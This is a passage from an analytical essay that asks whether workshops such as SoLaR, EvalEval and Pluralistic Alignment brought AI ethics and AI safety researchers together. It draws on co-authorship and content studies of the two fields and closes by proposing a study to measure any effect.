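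In *Imagining Dystopias*, a piece about the conference from Brown University's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign, Michelle Ding argues that Carlini's call for unity wrongly assumes that the two groups have equal support. Ding says that billionaires who profit from language models fund research on existential risk, while US government cuts fall disproportionately on the universities and civil society groups that do sociotechnical work. Ding welcomes a new $500 million programme from ten foundations, or $100 million a year, but doesn't compare it with funding for safety research.

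Carlini's analogy leaves room for this objection, since the people who worry about the climate usually live far from the plant. Ding makes a similar point: "People who have to imagine dystopias are not living in them." Recruiting researchers who now improve models could help both groups, but it wouldn't change which group has more money or political influence.

In CNTR's *We Can't Lose Focus!*, another attendee describes a talk by an unnamed speaker, who asked people to raise a hand if they thought AI would not replace all the important economic aspects of society. Only the writer did, and the speaker told them the talk probably wasn't for them. The writer stayed, heard a call for more research on governing the world after AGI, and left concerned that researchers were neglecting the police departments and immigration authorities that use AI now.

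A show of hands is poor evidence of what the audience believed, because people who were unsure or shy would also have kept their hands down. The speaker's reply is more revealing because it made accepting a forecast a condition of taking part. A person can doubt that AI will replace all work and still want to know what would happen if it replaced most of it. A government's dependence on its workers could weaken long before it disappeared. The essays come from one centre with a strong commitment to sociotechnical research, so they can't be taken to represent the more than one thousand people at COLM. Not everyone from the centre went to hear about AGI, either. CNTR's *Are Preferences the Currency of Democracy?* (2025) describes attending because developers increasingly use people's preferences to specify how AI systems should behave.

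Carlini told the audience that the right balance between present and future risks depended on how good models would become, and that nobody should work on the most speculative dangers if progress were about to stop. Companies were still building more capable and more general models in late 2026. This progress made Bengio's and Duvenaud's concerns harder to dismiss as science fiction, but researchers still disagreed about whether AGI was a sensible goal and who should have a say in choosing it.

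## Which other workshops invited both groups?

SoLaR's call covered almost every risk of language models, so authors could take part without addressing the other group's subject. Some other organisers chose a narrower problem relevant to both groups, such as whose values a model should follow. Five workshops in 2024 and 2025, some narrow and some nearly as broad as SoLaR, invited both groups through their calls or lists of speakers. Evaluating Evaluations (EvalEval) did not name alignment or safety researchers, but it attracted a few and grew into a research coalition that was still active in 2026.

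### Evaluating Evaluations

EvalEval met at NeurIPS on 15 December 2024, the day after the second SoLaR. NeurIPS had encouraged authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, but there was no standard way to assess that impact, according to EvalEval's *Evaluating Evaluations* (2024). The organisers wanted to develop one for generative AI.

Avijit Ghosh and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, led the team of twelve with Zeerak Talat. They started from a 2023 guide to measuring social impact by Solaiman, Talat and others. EvalEval also lists Lama Ahmad of OpenAI, Margaret Mitchell and Marie-Therese Png as contributors.

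EvalEval's organisers wanted to involve everyone with a stake in a system, "not just Machine Learning and AI experts", but the themes in their *Call for Tiny Papers* (2024) mostly belong to FATE research. They include stereotypes, privacy, the environmental impact of models and the labour of content moderators. None concerns alignment or loss of control.

Authors could submit up to two pages, either short research or a "provocation" that challenged accepted views. EvalEval's *Accepted Papers* (2024) lists nine talks and twenty posters. Only three of the 29 titles refer to safety or cybersecurity.

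Ghosh, Talat and colleagues set aside 90 minutes for participants to talk in small groups, according to their slides for the day. They split the time into four rounds and asked groups to report back after each of the first three. The questions included whether developers or outsiders should run tests, whether researchers can work on cultures other than their own, and how to avoid "death by a thousand taxonomies". The opening panel consisted of Su Lin Blodgett, Abigail Jacobs and Lee Wan Sie of Singapore's media and technology regulator, and included no alignment researcher.

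Some papers did connect the fields. Lujain Ibrahim, Saffron Huang, Lama Ahmad and Markus Anderljung wrote about which uses of AI to examine when evaluating its effects on society. Huang had led the project that trained a model on rules from the public, and Anderljung had led the first SoLaR's paper on outside scrutiny. Yi Zeng, Dawn Song, Bo Li and colleagues presented a safety test with risk categories taken from regulations and policies.

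Leif Hancox-Li and Borhane Blili-Hamelin asked in the title of their paper whether the ETHICS benchmark is "about ethics". Dan Hendrycks, who organised the 2022 Machine Learning Safety Workshop, led the team that built the benchmark. This kind of exchange needs a common subject, such as whether a test measures moral judgement, on which a critic of AGI and a safety researcher can both have expert opinions.

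### What the coalition studied next

After the workshop, the organisers formed a coalition with groups for research, infrastructure and organisation. Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI host it, according to EvalEval. The coalition's largest study so far is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at ICML in 2026.

They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 sources from after release, most of them by outsiders. They scored how much detail each gave on seven subjects from Solaiman and colleagues' guide. They gave 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague statement (such as that the developer checks for bias), 2 for a result on a named test, and 3 for a result with enough explanation to interpret it. For environmental and financial costs, they adapted the scale to cover hardware and resource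 use.

The table gives some developers' average scores for their own release reports.

| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | Data and moderation labour | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| EleutherAI | 0.75 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.61 |
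| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Hugging Face | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.43 |

Two of the coalition's hosts, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, scored below Google, Meta and OpenAI, which somewhat eases concern about the conflict of interest that Reuel and colleagues disclose. The scores measure only detail, so a developer could get a 3 for thoroughly describing a badly designed bias test.

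Outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64, compared with 0.77 for developers' own. Part of this gap probably comes from how the team found its sources. They searched for outside studies on each subject, so a study with nothing on bias would not have turned up in the search for bias. A developer's release report stayed in the sample even if it left out a subject, and scored zero for that subject.

The evidence that developers have cut back is stronger, because it compares the same companies over time. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. Across developers, the score for environmental costs fell from above 2 in mid-2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The score for bias changed less steadily. It dropped to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third, the highest since early 2023, although the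 third-quarter score covers only eleven models.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One said of bias that "[g]iven the current political climate [...] it's something we downplay". Another said companies leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. A third interviewee said toxic output gets more attention because businesses worry about their reputations.

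These results don't show whether companies reported less on bias while reporting more on catastrophic risks, so they can't be used to test the distraction charge. The team looked at reports by the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, which test for dangerous abilities and behaviour, but excluded them because subjects such as biosecurity were outside the study's scope. Scoring the same release reports for dangerous-capability tests would answer the question, and would be a natural joint project for the two groups.

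The coalition worked more closely with safety researchers in December 2025, when it hosted a one-day meeting in San Diego with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of California, San Diego. EvalEval's *Evaluating AI in Practice* (2025) records 121 attendees. The programme covered both statistical methods for estimating models' capabilities and "sociotechnical perspectives" on which tasks to test and what the results mean for society. Stella Biderman, a panellist at the first SoLaR, gave the keynote.

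In 2026 the coalition published Every Eval Ever, a common format and growing dataset for evaluation results. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes it as a response to costly and fragmented attempts to combine such data. Participants at a second EvalEval workshop, held in July at the language-processing conference ACL, worked on a similar database as a shared task. The workshop's panel discussed how developers design and use evaluations, according to MCML's *ACL 2026 Workshop on Evaluating Evaluations* (2026). This subject is broader than social impact, and safety testers can contribute as much to it as ethics researchers.

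### Pluralistic Alignment

The organisers of the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop argued that existing alignment methods could not capture people's conflicting values. They asked other disciplines for help and looked to governance and consensus-building for better methods. Their nine-member team included Maarten Sap, who also co-organised SoLaR that year.

NeurIPS scheduled the two workshops for the same day, 14 December 2024, along with one on algorithmic fairness. All three ran from about nine to five, so anyone who wanted to attend more than one had to divide the day between them. The philosopher Seth Lazar gave keynotes at both Pluralistic Alignment and the fairness workshop, according to MINT Research.

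The 2024 description invites "experts from various fields" without naming the fields, so the evidence that the organisers wanted both groups comes from the speakers. The NeurIPS page for *Keynote Talk* (2024) lists Lazar's subjects as "philosophy of computing and AI safety". Lazar had criticised narrow technical approaches to safety, and spoke at the fairness workshop about evaluating language models' ethical competence. The other keynote speakers included the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Michael Bernstein.

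NeurIPS's *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* lists more than 40 papers. In one, Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, including Luke Thorburn and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, proposed levels for judging how democratically people make decisions about AI. Thorburn had helped write the 2023 essay against dividing the field into two camps.

In *Pluralistic Alignment over Time*, Klassen et al. (2024) suggest applying a method from fairness research to alignment, in which fairness is evaluated over a series of decisions instead of one at a time. Suppose a system chooses a weekly film for a club in which half the members want comedies and half want documentaries. Each week's choice fails half the club, but if the system alternates, everyone gets their choice every other week. Klassen et al. call this temporal pluralism. It would not help with a decision that people can make only once, such as whether to have an operation.

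In *Model Plurality*, Lu and Van Kleek (2024) examine why developers' data, architectures and fine-tuning tend to produce similar models across the market, and what could encourage more variety. They suggest that more variety could make models both less biased and more robust, which would serve both groups.

The most pointed criticism came from Kasirzadeh, whose workshop paper, *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024), warns of "pluralistic value-washing". A company might advertise that its chatbot respects many values when it allows only trivial differences and one set of values still governs everything important. For example, the chatbot could let users choose a formal or friendly tone but give all of them the same answer about euthanasia. Kasirzadeh proposes "value cards" that would record what kind of pluralism a system has, so that outsiders could check such claims.

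Kasirzadeh also doubted that this research was connecting the fields. In the talk *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024), given two months before the workshop, Kasirzadeh said that papers on pluralism showed "not much concern about safety questions" and focused more on including different people's perspectives. If so, the word "alignment" in the workshop's title is only weak evidence that researchers worried about loss of control took part.

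The second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop, at ICML in Seoul on 11 July 2026, invited both groups more explicitly than the first. It invited experts from "AI safety, political philosophy, social science, and human-computer interaction" and divided its topics by discipline, including policy studies (Pluralistic Alignment Workshop, 2026). Liwei Jiang, another of SoLaR's 2024 organisers, had joined the organising team, and Kasirzadeh was one of four invited speakers.

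Other events had also taken up the subject. At NeurIPS's December tutorial, *Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Mitchell Gordon taught a part on pluralistic alignment and Yoshua Bengio ended with a safety argument for "scientist AI". In 2026 other researchers announced two more workshops, PlurVA-LLM and PANDORA. PANDORA's *Call for Papers* (2026) treats disagreement between annotators as a possible sign of differences in culture and experience, a point Kirk and colleagues had made about alignment datasets at the first SoLaR.

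### The closest call to SoLaR's

The Workshop on Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models (ResponsibleFM) took place in Mexico City on 30 November 2025, as part of NeurIPS. Its organisers promised to address "fairness, accountability, transparency, and safety", which is the FATE list with safety in place of ethics. They invited researchers, ethicists, policy-makers and affected communities.

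The wording resembles SoLaR's, but none of the fourteen organisers had run SoLaR. The only link is Yejin Choi, one of four advisers, who had helped run it in 2024. The workshop has stronger connections to the earlier "socially responsible" workshops. Canyu Chen, the first-named organiser, had presented a method for fair classification with blurred personal data at TSRML in 2022. Another adviser, Dawn Song, had helped organise both SRML meetings. Huan Zhang and Bo Li, who organised TSRML, co-authored two of the nine papers selected for talks.

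SoLaR's organisers named alignment as a topic. ResponsibleFM's *NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models* (2025) lists jailbreaks, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and "safety layers" among its topics, but not alignment or the control of more capable systems. As at TSRML, safety mostly means protection against attack and misuse. The main exception was Bengio's keynote on the safety and social impact of the most advanced models.

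The call featured fairness prominently and Aylin Caliskan gave a keynote on it, but none of the nine talks by authors had "bias" or "fairness" in the title. Their topics included safety risks in scientific laboratories, RLHF and AI companies charging for hidden operations. Another talk, by Yuexing Hao and colleagues, was apparently on the same medical research that Hao had presented at SoLaR seven weeks earlier.

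ResponsibleFM welcomed papers from outside computer science but, unlike SoLaR, had no separate track for them. Papers could be up to nine pages long. Submissions were due on 3 November and decisions on 7 November, so reviewers had four days, compared with 25 for SoLaR in 2024. Four days could easily have been too short to review a nine-page legal paper well.

### The remaining calls

Safe Generative AI, held at NeurIPS on 15 December 2024, also covered a wide range of topics. Its eight organisers included Bengio, and its *Call for Papers* (2024) lists bias, fairness and ethical implications as well as attacks and unreliable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. The organisers wrote that no workshop had focused on the safety of generative AI in the previous two years, but they overlooked the first SoLaR and Next Generation of AI Safety, an ICML workshop held in July 2024.

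A narrower series, Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety, had both names in its title. Social choice is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *Save the date 19+20 October* (Heitzig, 2024) announced a meeting at the European AI conference ECAI in Santiago de Compostela. *Call for submissions for SC4AI'25* (Holliday, 2024) invited papers for the next meeting, at the AAMAS conference in Detroit in May 2025, on topics including reinforcement learning from collective human feedback.

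The Private AI Governance workshop covered ways to govern AI other than regulation. It was held in Copenhagen in December 2025 at EurIPS, a European counterpart to NeurIPS. EurIPS's *Beyond Regulation* (2025) lists two people from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, and others from Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute.

| Workshop | Conference | Evidence that it invited both groups |
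|---|---|---|
| Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety | ECAI 2024, AAMAS 2025 | "AI Ethics and Safety" in the title |
| Pluralistic Alignment | NeurIPS 2024 | A keynote by Lazar, who worked on "AI safety" and spoke at the fairness workshop that day |
| Safe Generative AI | NeurIPS 2024 | "Bias and fairness issues" in the call, "AI safety concerns" in the description |
| ResponsibleFM | NeurIPS 2025 | "[F]airness, accountability, transparency, and safety" |
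| Private AI Governance | EurIPS 2025 | People from the Ada Lovelace Institute and Apollo Research |

Three other workshops are related but don't belong in the table. One is Next Generation of AI Safety, organised by Ian Kivlichan and eight colleagues, according to ICML's *Next Generation of AI Safety*. NextGenAISafety's *ICML 2024 Workshop on the Next Generation of AI Safety* (2024) opens with a call for new safety techniques in areas such as content moderation and training. The call is addressed to people who build safeguards, some of whom may study social harms, but not to ethics researchers.

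In 2024, Regulatable ML's organisers invited "ML and policy experts", two professions that each include people from both groups. Their *Call for Papers* (2025) moved towards alignment by asking for work on who is liable for harm caused by "misaligned or compromised AI agents" and on designs that avoid "runaway autonomy".

The Technical AI Governance workshop, at ICML in July 2025, was for people working on the tools that regulators need, such as ways to audit a model or detect problematic training data. It was to bring together AI researchers and "representatives from governance institutions", according to interface's *technical infrastructure for ai oversight*. The workshop's organisers had links to several of the other workshops. Those named in ICML's *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (2025) include Lisa Soder, who had co-written three governance papers at SoLaR in 2024, and Anka Reuel,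 a lead author of the EvalEval coalition's study.

The second Technical AI Governance workshop, in 2026, accepted six papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), one is about how governments might lose the option to control AI by delaying, and another is about restricting AI research. Kevin Wei, who organised the workshop with Soder, had also worked on the coalition's study of bias, labour and environmental reporting. Ethics and safety researchers can evidently meet at a workshop that invites neither group by name, if both need the same tools.

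### Does a narrow problem mix the groups better?

The argument for organizing a workshop around a narrow problem is that people have to discuss the same thing. If an ethics researcher and an alignment researcher both want to know whether a test is valid, one may have a method that the other lacks. Klassen et al.'s use of a fairness method in alignment is a small example.

No published comparison of narrow and broad workshops is known, and the indirect evidence is mixed. At SoLaR, 13 of 156 papers dealt with both groups' concerns. At EvalEval, three of 29 titles referred to safety or cybersecurity, a similarly small share, though titles are a rougher guide than abstracts. A workshop on a narrow problem can also discourage one group from attending if the problem is described in the other group's terms. "Social impact" is a phrase from ethics research, and an alignment researcher at NeurIPS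 on 15 December 2024 could choose Safe Generative AI or a workshop on safe agents instead of EvalEval.

SoLaR's organisers are not known to have published anything in the workshop's name afterwards, while EvalEval's formed a coalition from theirs that produced a large study and, within a year, held a meeting with a government safety institute. Having a defined problem probably helped EvalEval, because people could divide up the work and tell when a piece was finished. But Solaiman and Talat had also been working on the same guide since 2023, and the organisers gave participants a form to join the coalition and time in discussion groups to plan it. A broad workshop could copy the form and the discussion groups.

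The choice of problem may matter more than how narrow it is. Neither group can measure a model or combine people's preferences well alone. Ethics researchers know which people a test has left out, and alignment researchers know how a model can learn to pass a test without behaving well elsewhere. Organisers can also make people read each other's work. The 2026 Pluralistic Alignment call required at least one author of every submission to agree to review. A philosopher who submitted a paper might therefore have had to review an engineer's, unless the organisers matched reviewers to papers by field.

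## Did the workshops bring the two groups closer together?

No known published study has measured whether SoLaR or the related workshops led ethics and alignment researchers to work together. Two large studies of research papers show how far apart the groups were in the years the workshops took place.

Signs that the workshops brought the two groups closer would include researchers from both groups writing papers together, individuals starting to publish in both fields, and one field adopting the other's methods. For example, a paper at the Pluralistic Alignment workshop applied a fairness method to alignment. Attendance alone would not show that the groups had become closer. They could become closer without agreeing, since researchers can run a test together even if their forecasts differ.

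### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller looked at joint papers. They collected 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 at twelve venues: four large AI conferences, including NeurIPS, five language-processing venues, and three specialist conferences, including FAccT and AIES. They searched these papers for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "racial bias". They then used a language model to check the titles and abstracts of the 11,831 matching papers and discard those mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

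Roytburg and Miller label a paper "pure" safety if it has only safety keywords, "pure" ethics if it has only ethics keywords, and mixed if it has both. They label authors the same way, based on all of each author's papers. Their analysis of who works with whom includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
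| Authors with two or more papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

The main measure is homophily, the share of co-authorship links that join researchers in the same group. If a network has five links between safety researchers, three between ethics researchers and two between the groups, eight of its ten links stay within a group, so homophily is 80 per cent. Of the seven links that involve a safety researcher, five (71 per cent) stay within safety. Of the five that involve an ethics researcher, three (60 per cent) stay within ethics. The overall figure is higher than either because a link between the groups lowers both groups' figures but counts only once in the total.

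Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics. Some links would stay within a group by chance, so not all of this homophily shows a preference for one's own field. In the ten-link example, safety researchers are at 12 of the 20 link ends, and joining the ends at random would keep about 52 per cent of links within a group. The same calculation for the real network gives about 51 per cent, far below the observed 83.1 per cent.

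They also counted the pairs of researchers connected by a chain of co-authors. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, Ana is two links from Chloe. The table shows the percentage of pairs connected within a given number of links.

| Links | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 23.6 | 15.0 | 16.9 |
| 7 | 40.0 | 29.5 | 33.8 |

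To find out what chance would produce, Roytburg and Miller kept the network as it was and dealt out the safety and ethics labels at random. Within five links, this connected 21.5 per cent of cross-group pairs, compared with 16.9 per cent in reality. (The second figure happens to equal the share of links that cross between the groups, but it measures something else.)

Ethics researchers were less likely to be connected within five links to each other than to safety researchers, so some of the distance between the groups seems to come from ethics researchers having few connections in general. Within seven links, the share of cross-group pairs that were connected was only one percentage point below the average for same-group pairs, and the difference was not statistically significant.

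### Problems with the labels and the dates

Under the labelling rules that Roytburg and Miller describe, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together. A safety keyword in their joint paper would make the ethics author mixed, and an ethics keyword would make the safety author mixed. Yet 16.9 per cent of the links in the study join the two groups. The three homophily figures are also exactly consistent with one another if the calculation has only two groups. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have used a further rule to assign mixed authors to one group or the other, and they don't explain that rule.

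This matters because mixed authors are half the sample and probably include many of the people the workshops were meant to encourage. If a researcher works almost equally in both fields and the rule classifies them as a safety researcher, all their work with safety colleagues counts as insular. Roytburg and Miller have published their code and data, so others can check how much the result depends on the rule.

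The keywords are also crude. "Validation" and "testing" are on the safety list, so a paper on gender bias that mentions validation would count as mixed. A paper showing that a chatbot's safeguards fail more often in neglected languages might contain "red teaming" but no ethics keyword, and would then count as pure safety. In a trial on 225 papers, the keywords caught 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41 and 56 per cent. The language model's decisions agreed closely with those of two human readers, so it probably removed most of the irrelevant papers, but keywords still determined how the rest were labelled.

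The claim that a few people connect the fields needs similar caution. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors are on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains between the groups, but the figure is still 52.9 per cent when the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random. Most of the concentration is therefore unrelated to the division between safety and ethics. It probably arises because a few researchers with very many co-authors are on the shortest route between almost any two people in AI. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduces the top 1 per cent's share to zero with both the real and the random labels.

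In a more informative experiment, Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, and homophily rose from 83.1 to 90.7 per cent. This suggests that these authors account for a disproportionate share of the collaboration between the two groups. An organiser who wanted to change the network might achieve more by interesting a few of them than by attracting many students, though students have longer careers ahead of them.

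Even with perfect labels, the study could hardly have detected an effect of SoLaR. It leaves out most workshop papers because they are not in formal proceedings. It also combines six years into one network, and 51 per cent of the papers date from 2023 or earlier, when SoLaR had met at most once. The 2025 NeurIPS and ICML proceedings were not yet available, so two people who met at SoLaR in December 2024 and published at either conference in 2025 would be missing.

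*Whose Safety?* (2026) gives yearly figures on where researchers publish, but not on whom they write with. Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of all accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. Ethics research stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. Of the safety papers, 97.1 per cent appeared at mainstream venues and only 63 papers at the three ethics venues in the study. This supports the organisers' choice of NeurIPS, because few alignment researchers would have gone to a workshop at an ethics conference.

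However, publishing at the same venues has not led the two groups to study the same subjects. The four machine learning venues in the same study published 3,307 safety and ethics papers, 30 of which focused on race. *Whose Safety?* reports that research on racial harm grew only in step with ethics research and remained concentrated at the ethics venues.

### How papers in one field treat the other

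Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what papers say rather than who wrote them. They released the study in March 2026 and expanded it to 3,555 papers in October. They used a language model to score each paper on engagement, meaning how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions, and integration, meaning how far it brings the concerns of both fields together. The combinations of scores produce four "modes", shown here with the number of papers in each.

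| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Low engagement | Disengagement: 3,392 | Compartmentalized coexistence: 72 |
| High engagement | Radical confrontation: 32 | Critical bridging: 59 |

In radical confrontation, researchers treat the other field as an opponent to discredit. In compartmentalized coexistence, they present both fields' concerns together without discussing where the fields disagree. In critical bridging, they work on a shared problem while openly arguing about their differences.

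The study classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged from the other field. This doesn't mean that the same share of researchers ignore that field, because most papers in any subject are about a narrow technical question and have no reason to discuss a neighbouring field. The scoring instructions were also strict. An ethics paper about RLHF, a technique from alignment research, scores lowest on engagement unless it discusses alignment researchers' views. The study can therefore miss shared methods, which are one of the main ways the workshops could have succeeded. Human readers checked 272 papers, and their agreement with the model was good but not excellent, at 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

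More encouragingly, safety and ethics papers became more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers moved towards the ethics literature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured this by turning each paper into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. They warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform. Both groups also began studying the same chatbots after 2022, which would have made their vocabulary more similar even if they had never met.

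Safety and ethics researchers both work on explaining and testing models, and both also worry about weak governance, undisclosed training data, malicious use, and systems used in conditions unlike those they were trained in. But they often want different things from the same research. When a model's data changes, for example, safety researchers usually ask whether its performance falls, while ethics researchers often ask whether it becomes less fair.

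The 163 papers not classed as disengaged suggest that naming the other field's concern is easier than working on it. Depending on the mode, between 42 and 50 per cent of them discussed discrimination, exclusion or toxicity as a risk, compared with 35 per cent of disengaged papers. Only 18 to 25 per cent dealt with methods for making systems fairer, compared with 30 per cent of disengaged papers. These differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

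Evaluation looks like the best subject for joint work. About three-quarters of these papers from each field question what safety tests can prove. The theme is most common in coexistence papers, so researchers are making much the same argument without answering one another. A related subject is how safeguards interfere with each other. For example, training a model to be both robust and private is harder than training it to be only one of them. The rarest theme, addressed in only six papers, is whether many individually safe systems are safe together. The papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote on this theme include the agenda led by Usman Anwar, SoLaR's first-named organiser.

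Their sources for safety papers include NeurIPS's machine learning safety workshops from 2022 to 2024, but not SoLaR. They also excluded "sociotechnical AI safety" as a category, because it was unclear what the term meant in practice. Some of the work most likely to connect the fields may therefore be missing. Kasirzadeh also took part in these efforts, advising on Anwar's agenda and speaking at Pluralistic Alignment, and both researchers favour critical bridging.

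### Where SoLaR fits among the four modes

The relationship between the two groups at SoLaR was closest to compartmentalized coexistence. The organisers went beyond disengagement by inviting both groups, citing both literatures and putting talks from both on the same programme. But only 13 of the 156 papers addressed both groups' concerns, and very little in the programme required anyone to answer the other group's arguments.

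The 2024 panel is the best evidence for a more generous classification. Yoshua Bengio and Margaret Mitchell discussed whether to pursue AGI, which is close to what critical bridging means. But the panel took up only one hour of a long day, and the panellists are not known to have written a joint paper afterwards. The Stanford workshop of November 2023 is a better example of bridging, because a discussant, often from another field, had to respond to each speaker. EvalEval also moved towards bridging when its coalition held a meeting with the UK AI Security Institute. The 2022 workshops on social responsibility and on machine learning safety are examples of disengagement, because they did not name each other's communities.

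SoLaR divided its tracks by method rather than by field, so the tracks did not completely separate the two fields. But a shared reviewer pool does not ensure that anyone discusses the disagreement between the fields.

It isn't clear that SoLaR attracted more joint work than ordinary conferences do. Its 13 joint papers are 8 per cent of the total. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a stricter standard, and 131 papers, just under 4 per cent of their collection, scored high on integration. Roytburg and Miller used a looser standard, by which 9.5 per cent of the papers in their collection were mixed. A fair comparison would apply the same rules to SoLaR's papers and the main conference's papers from the same years.

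Roytburg and Miller recommend mixed review panels, which would have required SoLaR to end its separate reviewer pools. They also propose compulsory co-authorship between technical and social scientists, which is a riskier idea. That rule would certainly produce joint papers, but some would have a token second author, and a philosopher who knew no engineers could not submit at all. Roytburg and Miller see the same separation in the conference where they presented their work, run by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in different tracks.

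They also propose a joint benchmark that would require a model to resist jailbreaks and treat groups of people fairly at the same time. A workshop could run it as a competition. Researchers would then have a practical reason to learn each other's methods, since a team that knew only one field would probably fail half the test.

Coexistence may sometimes be the right outcome. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that some disagreements reflect real differences in values, and that bridging them could weaken AI governance in some cases. If ethics researchers want a product banned and safety researchers want it monitored, a compromise might satisfy neither group and fail to protect anyone. A workshop could still help by making clear whether the disagreement is about facts or values.

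### What happens on the other 364 days

A workshop lasts a day, but the communities that shape people's careers are active all year. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examine how the AI safety community sustains itself. They call it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and study four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

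These activities reinforce each other. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at a company that builds language models and spends evenings reading safety papers from the forums. At each stage, the same community helps the student decide which problems matter and what counts as evidence. A foundation linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, also helped by funding many of the community's projects in 2022, before the exchange went bankrupt.

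The prizes at the 2022 Machine Learning Safety Workshop rewarded authors for discussing existential risk, which gave newcomers a reason to learn the community's arguments. SoLaR offered no comparable reward for its optional statement on social impacts. That difference could easily determine which literature a doctoral student with one free month chooses to read.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes the related point that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its problems. But insularity is hard to judge by studying only one group, and Ahmed and colleagues deliberately did not study the ethics community in depth. That community also has its own conferences, reading lists and heroes. Ahmed and colleagues also describe safety researchers as dispersed across companies,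 universities and policy organisations, where they presumably meet people who disagree with them.

Some people work in both fields, and Bo and colleagues note that some of them have increasingly tried to map and close the gap. It is harder to establish whether a workshop creates such people or merely attracts them. In one small example, Su Lin Blodgett helped organise the first SoLaR workshop, which gave her far closer contact with alignment researchers than an attendee would have had, yet she did not co-author the agenda that Anwar led four months later.

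### A test that researchers could run

A better study would look at who SoLaR's participants wrote papers with before and after the workshop, and compare them with similar researchers who didn't take part. The names of accepted authors, speakers and organisers are public, but there is no public list of everyone who attended, so the study would measure the effect of having a role in the programme.

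Researchers would first label each person as ethics, alignment or neither, using only papers from before the workshop. This prevents later work with the other group from changing a person's label, as it does under Roytburg and Miller's rules. Human readers should check the labels because labeling by keyword is unreliable.

The next step is to find researchers for comparison who are similar in field, seniority, number of papers and record of working with the other group. That record is essential because people who submit to a workshop like SoLaR may already be unusually open to such collaboration. Authors whose papers SoLaR narrowly rejected would make an even better comparison because they also wanted to take part. Only the organisers have those names and scores, and they would need to protect the authors' privacy. Some rejected authors may have attended anyway, which would make the workshop's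 effect look smaller than it was.

The main outcome would be the share of people who gained a co-author from the other group within two years. Suppose it rose from 10 to 18 per cent among participants and from 10 to 15 per cent among the comparison researchers. The estimated effect of the workshop would be the difference between the two rises, or three percentage points. Without a comparison group, someone might attribute the full eight-point rise to the workshop.

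An effect that small would be hard to detect. SoLaR accepted 131 papers at its two NeurIPS meetings. If the ratio of authors to papers was about the same as in Roytburg and Miller's data, 3.2 to 1, those papers had roughly 420 authors. A study comparing them with an equal number of other researchers could, at best, reliably detect an effect of seven or eight points, and would usually miss a three-point effect. Adding authors from Pluralistic Alignment and EvalEval would help. Researchers could already study the first SoLaR this way and could include the second from mid-December 2026, though they should count preprints because formal publication takes longer.

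Counting co-authored papers would still miss people who learned something and used it alone. To measure shared methods, readers who didn't know which authors had taken part in the workshops could record whether each later paper used a technique from the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately designed their scores to give little credit for borrowing a technique, so those scores would not be enough for this.

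Organisers of future workshops could get stronger evidence by running an experiment with discussion groups like EvalEval's. They could randomly assign each participant to a mixed group or to a group from their own field, so that the two sets of participants would start out equally interested in the workshop. Any lasting difference in whom they wrote papers with afterwards would then be due to the conversations or to chance, and organisers could repeat the experiment each year until they had enough participants to tell which.
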